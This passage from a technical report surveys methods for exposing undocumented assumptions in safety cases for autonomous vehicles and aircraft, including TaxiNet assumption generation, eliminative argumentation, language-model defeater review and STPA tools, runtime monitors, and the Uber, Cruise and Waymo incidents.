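Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the network out of the analysis. Their example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

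The tool needs these limits, a model of the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves. The simplest version has three bands for position and three for heading, so the network has nine possible outputs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Check that the aircraft stays safe if the network is always right. If it doesn't, the fault is in the controller or the movement of the aircraft.
2. Replace the network with an unknown component that can give any of the nine outputs at any time.
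3. Mark every state in which the aircraft breaks a limit. Then work backwards, marking each earlier state from which no output can prevent this.
4. Remove the outputs that lead to marked states. The sequences that remain are the ones that keep the aircraft safe.

If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing further right, it must turn left. Three of the nine outputs make the controller turn left: the correct one, one with the wrong position and one with the wrong heading. The network can therefore make some errors without endangering the aircraft. Rules like this partially substitute for the specification that a learned component lacks. The project's industry partner uses them to help write requirements for the network.

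With nine outputs, the model had 99 states, the assumption had seven, and the calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. With 303 outputs, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. Most of the increase in time came at the end, when doubling the number of position bands from about 50 to about 100 multiplied the time by 28. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models could become too slow to analyse.

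A network may still violate the assumption computed for it. The researchers estimated TaxiNet's errors from 11,108 images. In their published model of these errors, when the aircraft is in the left-hand band, the network places it in the centre band 68% of the time. They then calculated the probability that the network would violate a version of the assumption that refers only to its outputs. This probability approached 1 as the aircraft taxied for longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. This version is stricter than necessary because it has to guarantee safety without information about the aircraft's real position, so a violation doesn't always mean that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

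A condition on outputs alone would be useless for the braking car, because "no pedestrian" is the right output on an empty street but a fatal one when someone is crossing. The only output that guarantees the car won't hit anyone is a constant report of a pedestrian, which would keep the car from driving at all.

A condition that also refers to the real pedestrian works better. On dry asphalt, the network or the radar must report the person by the time the car is 23.9 metres away. This condition covers people with umbrellas and people who step backwards off the kerb, without anyone having to list them. But engineers still have to find out when the sensors meet it, which is the original difficulty with assumption B, that pedestrians resemble those in the training data.

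The model of the aircraft can also contain undocumented assumptions. In the TaxiNet model, a command to turn left always turns the aircraft left. This may be false on an icy taxiway, but the tool can't produce a condition about ice because the model has no variable for grip.

### Conditions on light and sun

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) compute conditions on the surroundings instead of on the network's outputs. For one case, an aircraft that lands by camera, they simulated the flight but used the system's actual vision code. They varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal brightness, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway.

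The algorithm collects about 40,000 position estimates under different conditions and fits a bound on the error at each point of the approach. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if the errors stay within the bound. If the aircraft could leave its approach corridor, the algorithm drops the lighting conditions that cause large errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups, and repeats the calculation.

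After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed an area where the ambient light was close to normal and the sun was about 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction. The researchers traced this to glare, which made the runway too bright for the vision system to find its reference points. At the same sun angles, some dim conditions were safe because the sun made up for the lack of ambient light. As with the self-parking car, separate ranges for ambient light and sun angle couldn't express these results.

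All 30 random landings under the accepted conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 under the rejected conditions left it. In a second case, a drone flew through a series of gates in varying fog and light. It stayed on course in all 20 flights under the accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 under the rejected conditions.

These results show that the algorithm found a real boundary, but 30 successful landings are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The mathematical guarantee applies only while the vision errors stay within the fitted bound, which contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. In one of the 30 landings, the aircraft left the region the algorithm calculated but stayed in the corridor.

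### Learning a condition from passed and failed tests

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool, EPIcuRus. It takes a requirement in formal logic and a model of a component in Simulink, a common language for modelling control systems. The tool first checks whether the requirement always holds or never holds, since neither case calls for an assumption. If neither is true, it simulates the component with many inputs, labels each test as a pass or a fail, and fits a readable condition that separates the passes from the fails.

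A model checker, a program that examines all possible behaviours of a model, then tries to prove that the condition guarantees the requirement. If the proof fails, the tool runs more tests and tries again.

The proof matters because a learner can put a boundary in slightly the wrong place. Suppose the braking car fails a simulated test at a friction of 0.40 and passes at 0.44. A learner might set the boundary at 0.41, which fits both tests, but at that friction the car needs 35.5 metres to stop. EPIcuRus made a similar error with a controller for two water tanks. One learned condition allowed an input of up to 0.5855, although the safe limit was 0.58.

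The evaluation began with 94 requirements for 12 models, 11 of them from Lockheed Martin and one from the satellite company LuxSpace. The model checker couldn't handle 27 of the requirements. It proved that 47 others always held and refuted one more, leaving 19 that needed an assumption. Testing these with differently shaped input signals gave 32 cases.

The researchers compared three ways of learning the condition. A decision tree compares one variable at a time with a fixed number. Random search tries formulas at random, while genetic programming repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones. The researchers ran each method 100 times per case, for one hour each time.

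| Learner | Cases solved at least once, out of 32 | Runs with a proved condition | Sample inputs allowed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 26 | 46.7% | 30 |
| Random search | 22 | 48.9% | 42 |
| Genetic programming | 31 | 47.9% | 50 |

Genetic programming solved the most cases. Its conditions were also the least restrictive, so they were probably closest to the weakest assumption. But a case counts toward the tool's 31 out of 32 if just one run in 100 succeeded. A single run with any of the learners was slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

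The satellite was harder. Its control software should command almost no torque when the satellite already points in the right direction. The researchers and engineers worked out a ten-term condition by hand, and found errors in the satellite's design documents while doing so. In 100 five-hour runs, EPIcuRus often recovered the two most influential terms, which involve the satellite's rotation about two of its axes, but rarely the others. The model checker couldn't prove any of these conditions. With settings that favoured simpler formulas, 16 of 100 runs produced a proved condition, or about one for every six hours of computing.

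Gaaloul and colleagues describe a trade-off in which less restrictive conditions tend to be harder to prove. For the satellite, engineers who already knew the condition had told them what form it would take. A team with a new system would have to guess the form or try several.

The evaluation provides little evidence about learned components. One of the Lockheed Martin models was a small neural network, but neither of its two requirements was among the 19 that needed an assumption. The method also needs a model checker that can analyse the component, because without a proof the learned condition only summarises the tests. A large vision network would be far beyond what most model checkers can analyse.

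### Searching a simulator for a broken assumption

If engineers have written down an assumption, they can use a simulator to look for circumstances that make it false. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a car whose doors lock when it moves and unlock when it stops. The software detects movement from wheel sensors.

The researchers began with an STPA and turned its results into logical statements. They could then prove that the doors are locked exactly when the car is moving, provided that two signals work and that the wheels turn exactly when the car moves. Negating the last assumption breaks the proof and gives an abstract loss scenario, in which the car is moving but its wheels are not turning.

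To find out whether this could happen, they used CARLA, a driving simulator, and explored eight physical factors, including road friction, wheel torque and drag on the car's body. It happened when road friction dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 or less while the car was moving. The car skidded, and the software's rules would unlock its doors.

The braking car relies on almost the same assumption when it releases its brakes because the wheels have stopped. STPA identified that assumption, and a simulator search could find the friction at which it becomes false. The friction value of 0.5 from the door-lock study wouldn't apply here, because it depends on the simulated car and how it was driven.

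Innes and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They connected the logical statements to the simulator by hand, and found that equating "moving" with the car's speed and "wheels turning" with wheel speed was too crude. Their example is closely related to the Warsaw aircraft accident, so they had a good idea of what to look for. A fairer test would start with an assumption whose weakness the researchers didn't already know.

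A search like this can also find failures that no design could avoid, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out two metres in front of the car. *AIProbe*, a tool in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025), checks for these cases by giving the same task to a separate planning program. If the planner succeeds where the system failed, the system is probably at fault. If the planner also fails, the task may be impossible in those surroundings, and engineers may need to exclude such surroundings from the ODD.

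### Operating conditions from records

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive a whole ODD from records of past operation. Each record is a point in a space of parameters, such as speed and altitude. The method surrounds every point with a bell-shaped function whose value is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the values *α₁*, *α₂* and so on at any new point into a single score:

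*α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)*

If two records each contribute 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-out records. Engineers can also supply points they know are outside the ODD, and the method narrows the nearby functions until those points score below a chosen limit.

The researchers tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose intended ODDs were already known. They used 622,110 records for the system that commands vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of conditions like those in the records, it rejected 41% of the test points inside the vertical ODD and 54% of those inside the horizontal one.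 The 10% limit applies only if future conditions resemble the recorded ones, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD.

This method starts from operating data, whereas the others start from a safety claim. Christensen and colleagues state that the result describes where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the braking car's records included many winter drives, packed snow would be inside the car's ODD even though the car can't stop on it in time. The method therefore shows where a system has operated, but a team would still need a calculation like the one for friction to find where it can operate safely.

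### Variables that no one has named

All these methods vary only the quantities that someone has specified: light and sun angle for the landing aircraft, eight physical factors for the door lock, and the recorded parameters for collision avoidance. They can find unknown values of those quantities, but they can't identify a quantity that nobody thought to include.

The friction limit of 0.42 has this problem too. The formula contains speed, delay, gravity and friction, but not the slope of the road. On a street that drops one metre in every ten, gravity pulls the car forward, so the minimum friction rises to about 0.52. An engineer who put 0.42 in the safety case would document assumption A but add an undocumented assumption that the road is level.

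Earlier work on TaxiNet used one error model for all lighting conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that the network estimated an aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so they analysed each kind of lighting separately. For a given sequence of lighting conditions, they could compute the weakest condition on the aircraft's starting position that keeps the probability of failure below a chosen limit. However, they assumed that an expert can list the relevant conditions and provide images for each.

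Writing a formal proof doesn't necessarily lead people to name such variables. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers that give formal guarantees for systems that combine software with physical machinery. It extracted 423 assumptions and found that the papers often described assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

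Engineers could also learn the variables from data, by training a second network to recognise images unlike those in the training set. This network might react to a large umbrella even if nobody had thought of umbrellas. But unfamiliar images are not always unsafe, and familiar ones are not always safe, since the person detector may work well on someone in an unusual coat and miss someone in ordinary clothes. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors of this kind out of their method because these would need their own training and safety assurance, and even their own ODD. The second network would therefore add undocumented assumptions of its own.

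Language models could also suggest variables. *AutonomyLens* (2026) uses one to specify, run and analyse simulated missions, especially for drones, boats and other systems that operate in less orderly surroundings than roads. Wind, currents, animals and the loss of satellite navigation can all affect these systems. A language model could well suggest umbrellas as a variable to the braking car's engineers, who could then vary the umbrella's size and compute the largest one at which the car still stops. As with synthetic rain, they would have to assume that simulated umbrellas affect the network as real ones do.

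## Reviewing the written argument, by people and by language models

A reviewer can start from the finished safety case, whereas hazard analysis starts from the system and methods that compute conditions start from a model of it. The reviewer looks for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Negating a defeater often reveals an undocumented assumption. For example, a claim that would fail if someone moved the camera assumes that no one has moved it.

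### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein distinguish three kinds of defeater in *Eliminative Induction*. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a circumstance in which the evidence is sound but the conclusion may still be false.

Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The conclusion is false if Tweety is a penguin, and the premise is false if Tweety is a bat. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, the premise is true but the conclusion is doubtful.

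Their method later became known as eliminative argumentation. Engineers list their doubts about a claim, break them down into more specific ones, and try to eliminate each with evidence or argument. A successful test supports the claim only if someone can identify a doubt that it removes.

In one example, the claim is that the markings on a keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues raise six doubts, including that the reviewed design is not the current one, that the users were atypical, and that the conditions of use were atypical. They treat all but the last two as eliminated and write the result as 4|6, or "four out of six", which is not a probability.

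This score is easy to misuse, because a team that never thought of the last two doubts would score 4|4 while knowing less. Goodenough and colleagues therefore give little weight to the second number and focus on the list of remaining doubts.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask engineers to make each step of the argument deductive where they can, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This usually requires a side claim, an extra premise that makes the step valid. If the engineers can't find the right one, they mark the gap with a placeholder such as "something missing here".

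*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record doubts about a safety argument, which it calls defeaters. An engineer can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. Until someone investigates it, the software treats that part and the claims that rest on it as unsupported, so the team can't close the case. If the doubt proves justified, the team must change the system or the argument, or accept a small flaw as a residual risk. If it proves unfounded, it can stay in the file as a comment for later reviewers. This process puts the condition in writing once an engineer has thought of it, but the report leaves the search for defeaters to a separate document.

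### "The detector passed its tests"

Suppose the safety case for the car that brakes for pedestrians contains this step: the detector passed its tests, therefore it detects pedestrians on the road. The doubts from the keypad example need little rewording:

| Target | Doubt | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone has seen the car miss a pedestrian on the road. | A need to search drivers' reports |
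| Evidence | The detector that passed is not the one in the car. | Assumption E |
| Evidence | The camera was at a different angle during the tests. | Assumption E |
| Inference | The pedestrians in the tests were atypical. | Assumption B |
| Inference | They crossed the road in atypical ways. | Assumption B |

The team could bring the step closer to a deduction by adding a side claim that the car has the same detector and camera setup that passed the tests, and that pedestrians in town look and cross like those in the tests. This puts assumptions B and E in the safety case, where someone has to support them. An engineer can support E by comparing software versions and checking the camera's alignment, but to support B, the team has to compare its test images with the town's streets.

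Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

*weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))*

where *P(e | c)* is the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true, and *P(e | not c)* is its probability if the claim is false. Let *c* be the claim that the detector rarely misses people with large umbrellas. None of the test images shows a large umbrella, so the measured miss rate of 2% was equally likely whether *c* is true or false, and its weight is zero. If the team tested 100 people with large umbrellas and the detector missed only two, the weight would be close to 1, because a detector that misses 60% of them would almost never do so well.

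Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgments such as "low" or "high" rather than numbers. In their example, which resembles assumption E, evidence that a test procedure worked on the previous version of a system has no weight for requirements that have changed since.

Someone still has to think of umbrellas before calculating that weight, but the doubt about atypical pedestrians at least gives the team a reason to look for people missing from the tests. None of the hazard analysis methods had a direct prompt for assumption B, so this adds to what they cover.

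Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, suggest another reason to doubt the inference: a network can be accurate and still dangerous. They describe a lane-keeping network whose training data include no examples of removed lane markings. On the road, the network may locate the traces of the old markings correctly and guide the car into the neighbouring lane. A test that measures only how accurately the network locates markings would count this as a success.

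### What reviewers have found

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system certified under safety standards that include the car industry's ISO 26262. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company prepared safety cases for it in six different years from 2010 to 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers used eliminative argumentation and found more than 20 problems that the earlier work had missed. Some took time to fix, and the company had to submit 13 requests to the certification body with plans for fixing them.

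Much of the improvement came from asking people for exceptions to an assumption instead of asking whether it held. Programmers had said yes when asked whether they always published the results of an automatic code check with their changes. But when asked whether they could think of any exceptions, some said that colleagues didn't always publish new results after revising a change. These programmers had worried about this for some time but had never thought it serious enough to report.

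Another problem was closer to assumption B. The company tests its system by deliberately introducing errors, and the engineers couldn't rule out that these errors differed from the random ones that occur in use. They found that the tests were not fully representative.

This is a company's account of its own work, without a comparison group, and a seventh review using any new method might have found some of the problems. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he gives. But they hadn't, even though the company had also been writing a second version of each argument, in a different notation, to convince its own safety engineers.

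The programmers already knew about the missing code checks, so the reviewers only had to ask the right question. Asking should work for assumption E too, because a mechanic who says the workshop always realigns the camera may still remember a day when it didn't. It is less likely to reveal an umbrella problem that no one has noticed.

Reviewers may also miss the same assumptions as the people who wrote the argument. Engineers who chose the training images, or work beside those who did, are likely to think the people in them look typical. Bloomfield and Rushby also point to confirmation bias, since people who write a safety case set out to support the system. Outside reviewers help, but they usually see the case only occasionally and late in its development. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where outside experts could challenge their argument templates for autonomous systems.

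Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. But a team that knows little about the original argument may raise irrelevant objections. The idea was also untested when Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, ask how much a search for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis. They point out that some published defeaters are failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which a hazard analysis should already include. Reviewers therefore have good reason to concentrate on the inferences, where the doubts about typical pedestrians arise.

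### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a safety case in seconds and has no stake in defending it, so researchers give models part of the argument and ask for defeaters. In an early test that Graydon and Lehman summarise, a model looked for defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found. The test predates May 2025, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

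*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports an evaluation of 171 defeaters that GPT-4 proposed for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Each defeater was supposed to specify what was wrong, where in the argument, and why. Reviewers judged that about 52% gave concrete information on all three points and that about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

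Eight practitioners then used the method while developing safety cases, and added about 32% of the model's suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model. About 23% came only from people, so a team that relied on the model alone would have missed them. If both percentages refer to the same total, people and the model both found the remaining 47%. The practitioners found the model most useful as a check after their own first pass. This order also prevents the model's list from influencing that first pass.

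Viger argues that invented defeaters are fairly harmless because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. This is right for a single suggestion, but the practitioners rejected about two for every one they added, and each takes time to consider. A long list may also give the impression that nothing is missing. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model is a different task from thinking up doubts, and that no one knows how well people supervise.

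It is also hard to say which suggestions are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two experts' ratings of the GPT-4 defeaters. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The experts agreed on the "why" part of 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters (56%). Chance alone would have given 57%, so kappa was about −0.02. The highest kappa for any part was 0.44. The 52% figure for concrete defeaters therefore depends a lot on who rated them.

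Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating instead. They tested it mainly on defeaters on which the experts had disagreed. For the "why" part of 42 cruise control defeaters, the program gave 40 the top rating, while one expert gave that rating to 27 and the other to 22. Giving almost every defeater the top rating is consistent, but it doesn't help engineers decide which doubts to pursue. The program's agreement with each expert on the "what" and "why" parts ranged from −0.09 to 0.34.

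Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments and found no convincing evidence that the models were effective. Several studies tested whether a model could reproduce published examples, which may have been in its training data and were much smaller than real safety cases. The survey dates from May 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. It also suggests that if models learn common patterns of defeaters, researchers should also test people who have a checklist of those patterns. That would still be a fairer comparison, and the keypad doubts would be a good start for the checklist.

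### Language models that run STPA

Models can also carry out a hazard analysis themselves. The simplest way is to give a model a description of the system and ask for every unsafe case, but models list few cases this way. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, tried this with four models on 100 patents and got about four cases per patent on average. When the models instead listed the components and a program combined them with the possible unsafe actions, the average rose to 111.

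Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, divide the work similarly in a tool called Constitutional Meta-STPA. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, which shows what each controller commands. A fixed program then creates a slot for every combination of a controller, a command and one of the four ways a command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. For the braking car, the model would have to address the case in which the controller releases the brakes too soon.

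The "constitution" is a list of 29 principles in the model's instructions. Of these, 21 govern the analysis (for example, the model must not invent safety standards). The other eight govern the tool's operation, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. The researchers derived these eight by applying STPA to the tool. The tool also runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording and overconfidence. If the checks find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or email a report unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the checks.

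The researchers tested the principles with 20 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or leaving out a type of unsafe action. The 21 analysis principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect, and adding the eight principles about the tool also made almost no difference.

These scores show that specific instructions make a model write more careful analyses, but they don't measure how many real hazards it finds. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from human experts and that the scoring reflects their own idea of what is safe.

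In another test, the tool analysed its own design, and a program searched the results for keywords related to the eight operating principles. Two strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered all eight between them, while two weaker ones covered three. But the weaker pair also reached eight when the researchers roughly doubled the length of the tool's description without adding any components. The measure therefore depends partly on how much text the models read and write.

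Chen and Fleming do compare their models' output with reference answers, but only for lists of components such as sensors and actuators. They put the same question to a model in up to four different ways and merged the answers:

| Procedure | Share of real components found | Share of listed items that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Four questions, merged | 92.1% | 16.9% |
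| Four questions, then four rounds of checking | 81.4% | 73.8% |

Most of the remaining errors in the last row were duplicates, such as one sensor under two names, rather than invented components.

Together, the four questions missed 7.9% of the components. The theory behind the method assumes that the questions miss components independently, in which case they would have missed only 0.344⁴, or 1.4%, less than a fifth as many. Some components are evidently hard to find however the question is worded, just as a child behind a parked van is hard for both of the braking car's sensors to detect.

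### Why a full table can be incomplete

A program can guarantee that every slot has an entry, but which slots exist depends on the commands the model lists. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 entries per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Each command has four slots, so GPT-4o listed about 11 commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 about 46. (This assumes that the counts include slots marked "not applicable", which seems likely because the totals for single runs are all multiples of four.) Every slot had an entry in both cases, but GPT-4o's tables left out most of the commands that Claude Sonnet 4 listed. Some of the extra commands may be trivial or duplicates, and only a comparison with an expert analysis could settle whether they are.

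Gaps in the lists also compound when a program pairs their entries. If one list contains 81% of the real sensors and the other contains 81% of the real actuators, the table will contain only about 66% of the real pairs.

An entry can also be wrong. One of the five models, DeepSeek-V3, broke off in the middle of its answer in eight slots. The tool logged these failures but recorded the entries as "not applicable", so an engineer who reads only the table may mistake them for the model's answers.

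Even a correct entry may cover only one of several dangerous contexts. For the braking car, "the controller brakes too late when a pedestrian is in the car's path" fills the timing slot. Braking so early that it surprises the driver behind belongs in the same slot, but the program cannot detect that it is missing.

The tool is also limited in finding undocumented assumptions because it stops after writing constraints for the unsafe control actions. It doesn't write loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe command could come about. In the braking example, the van, the locked wheels and the sliding tyres came from the scenarios. A model could write scenarios too, but a program would have no fixed list of causes from which to create the slots.

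Chen and Fleming's method also assumes that the document contains all the relevant information. This is reasonable for extracting components from a patent, but an undocumented assumption is by definition missing from the safety analysis. A model may still infer it from general knowledge, as it might infer that windscreens need replacing. General knowledge won't reveal that a particular workshop refits cameras at the wrong angle, but the model can suggest asking the mechanics.

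## Assumptions discovered in operation

If a mechanic refits a car's cameras at the wrong angle, the error has observable effects once the car is back in use. The detector places people slightly to one side, and drivers have to brake when the car should have. Whether engineers learn of the problem before anyone is hurt depends on what they measure and how soon they look at the results.

### Turning an assumption into a measurement

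Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to protect each recorded assumption with actions that keep it true, actions that limit the damage if it becomes false, and "signposts", which are events after which engineers should check the assumption again. Assumption E is that the detector and camera are unchanged since testing. To keep it true, the manufacturer could require workshops to realign the camera after replacing a windscreen. To limit the damage if it becomes false, the car could warn the driver if the camera's view has shifted. Every software update would be a signpost.

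UL 4600 has a similar tool called a safety performance indicator. This is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if no one has been hurt. The car that brakes for pedestrians could have these indicators:

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A: enough grip | Friction, estimated when the anti-lock brakes engage | Below 0.42 |
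| B: pedestrians resemble the training data | How often the network misses people the radar reports | Above the miss rate in the tests |
| C: the sensors miss people independently | How often the driver brakes for someone neither sensor reported | Above 1 in a million encounters |
| D: an attentive driver | How often the driver does not respond to a warning | Above 1 in 10 warnings |
| E: detector and camera unchanged | Software version and camera angle at start-up | Any difference from the tested setup |

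A few incidents can refute assumption C. Under the fault tree's figures, independent sensors would both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Suppose that in three of the first 100,000 encounters, the driver braked for someone neither sensor had reported. The expected number was 0.1, and the probability of three or more by chance was about 1 in 6,000. The engineers could then watch the recordings and find the parked vans.

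They could find the vans even if no one had written down assumption C, because this indicator counts missed people whatever the reason. A friction measurement, however, can't reveal a problem with umbrellas. A team therefore needs some indicators that count near misses regardless of their cause. A driverless car has no one at the wheel to brake, so its operator has to use other signs, such as sudden stops, passengers' complaints and police citations.

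### Monitors that run with the system

Fleet indicators build up over many trips. A runtime monitor checks conditions during a trip, so the system can slow down, stop or hand over control. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

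- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits in its ODD.
- The out-of-distribution monitor looks for images unlike the training images. It rejects an image if its brightness, colour saturation, complexity or amount of edges is extreme by the standards of the training set.
- The model-scope monitor compares values inside the network with those from correct detections during training.

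The network was wrong on about 20% of the 2,212 test images, by a strict standard for how closely it had to locate the runway. The percentages in this table follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Model-scope | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

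Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught about half of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, and only the model-scope monitor did much better than chance. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor. The safety claim doesn't cover an aircraft outside its ODD, so the monitor should reject images taken there even if the network reads them correctly. The out-of-distribution monitor was also deliberately simple. But the three monitors together rejected 31% of all the images even though the network had read them correctly, and Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

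An ODD monitor can check only conditions that someone has listed and that the system can measure. The landing system's ODD requires clear daylight and no bad weather, but the dataset had no weather information, so the monitor did not check the weather. Before training the network, Dario and colleagues also applied the ODD's position and angle limits to the 12,212 training images, found that only 64% were within them, and removed the rest.

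An out-of-distribution monitor can react to a condition that no one has named, but only if the condition changes something the monitor measures. In one experiment, a monitor rejected every image with heavy added noise. A moderate "frosted" blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39%, but the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without the blur.

A large umbrella would hardly change the brightness or colour of a street scene, so the braking car could have the same problem. A model-scope monitor might not help either. The one in the landing study examined the boxes that the network drew around detected objects, and a network draws no box around a pedestrian it overlooks.

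Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a graded response for their self-parking car. A Bayesian network uses current measurements of conditions such as rain, fog and light to estimate how likely the object detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is. The conditions come from a hazard analysis, so a condition the analysts overlooked has no effect on the estimate.

### Tempe and San Francisco

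Accidents and recalls provide real examples of false premises. The companies have not published their complete safety cases, so outsiders can't tell which premises the engineers had written down. Where neither the company nor an investigator has named the premise, outsiders have to infer it from what the car did.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) quotes a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph. At that speed, the car was about 113 metres away. It would have needed about 40 metres to stop on a dry road, assuming a half-second delay before braking.

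The NTSB's findings identify two false premises. One was that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere.

The other assumption, D, was that the driver watches the road. Uber's design did not let the software brake in an emergency to reduce the force of a collision, and relied on the operator to step in. She was looking towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second employee in each car and allowed the software to brake in emergencies.

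The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise said in its recall that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

That explanation suggests an assumption that the software could identify a collision well enough to decide whether to move afterwards. Pulling over is a sensible safeguard, since a stopped car in traffic is dangerous, but it introduced this assumption, just as the switch that lets pilots turn off collision warnings introduced one. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar collision.

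### A towed truck and a school bus

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, issued its first recall in February 2024. Two of its cars in Phoenix had hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo found that this orientation had caused its software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. The underlying assumption appears to be that a vehicle's orientation shows where it is going. Waymo updated the software. The second collision shows that identical cars in a fleet can repeat a mistake before anyone has had time to study it.

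A later recall stemmed from software that Waymo released in August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights judged that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on. Waymo gives this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

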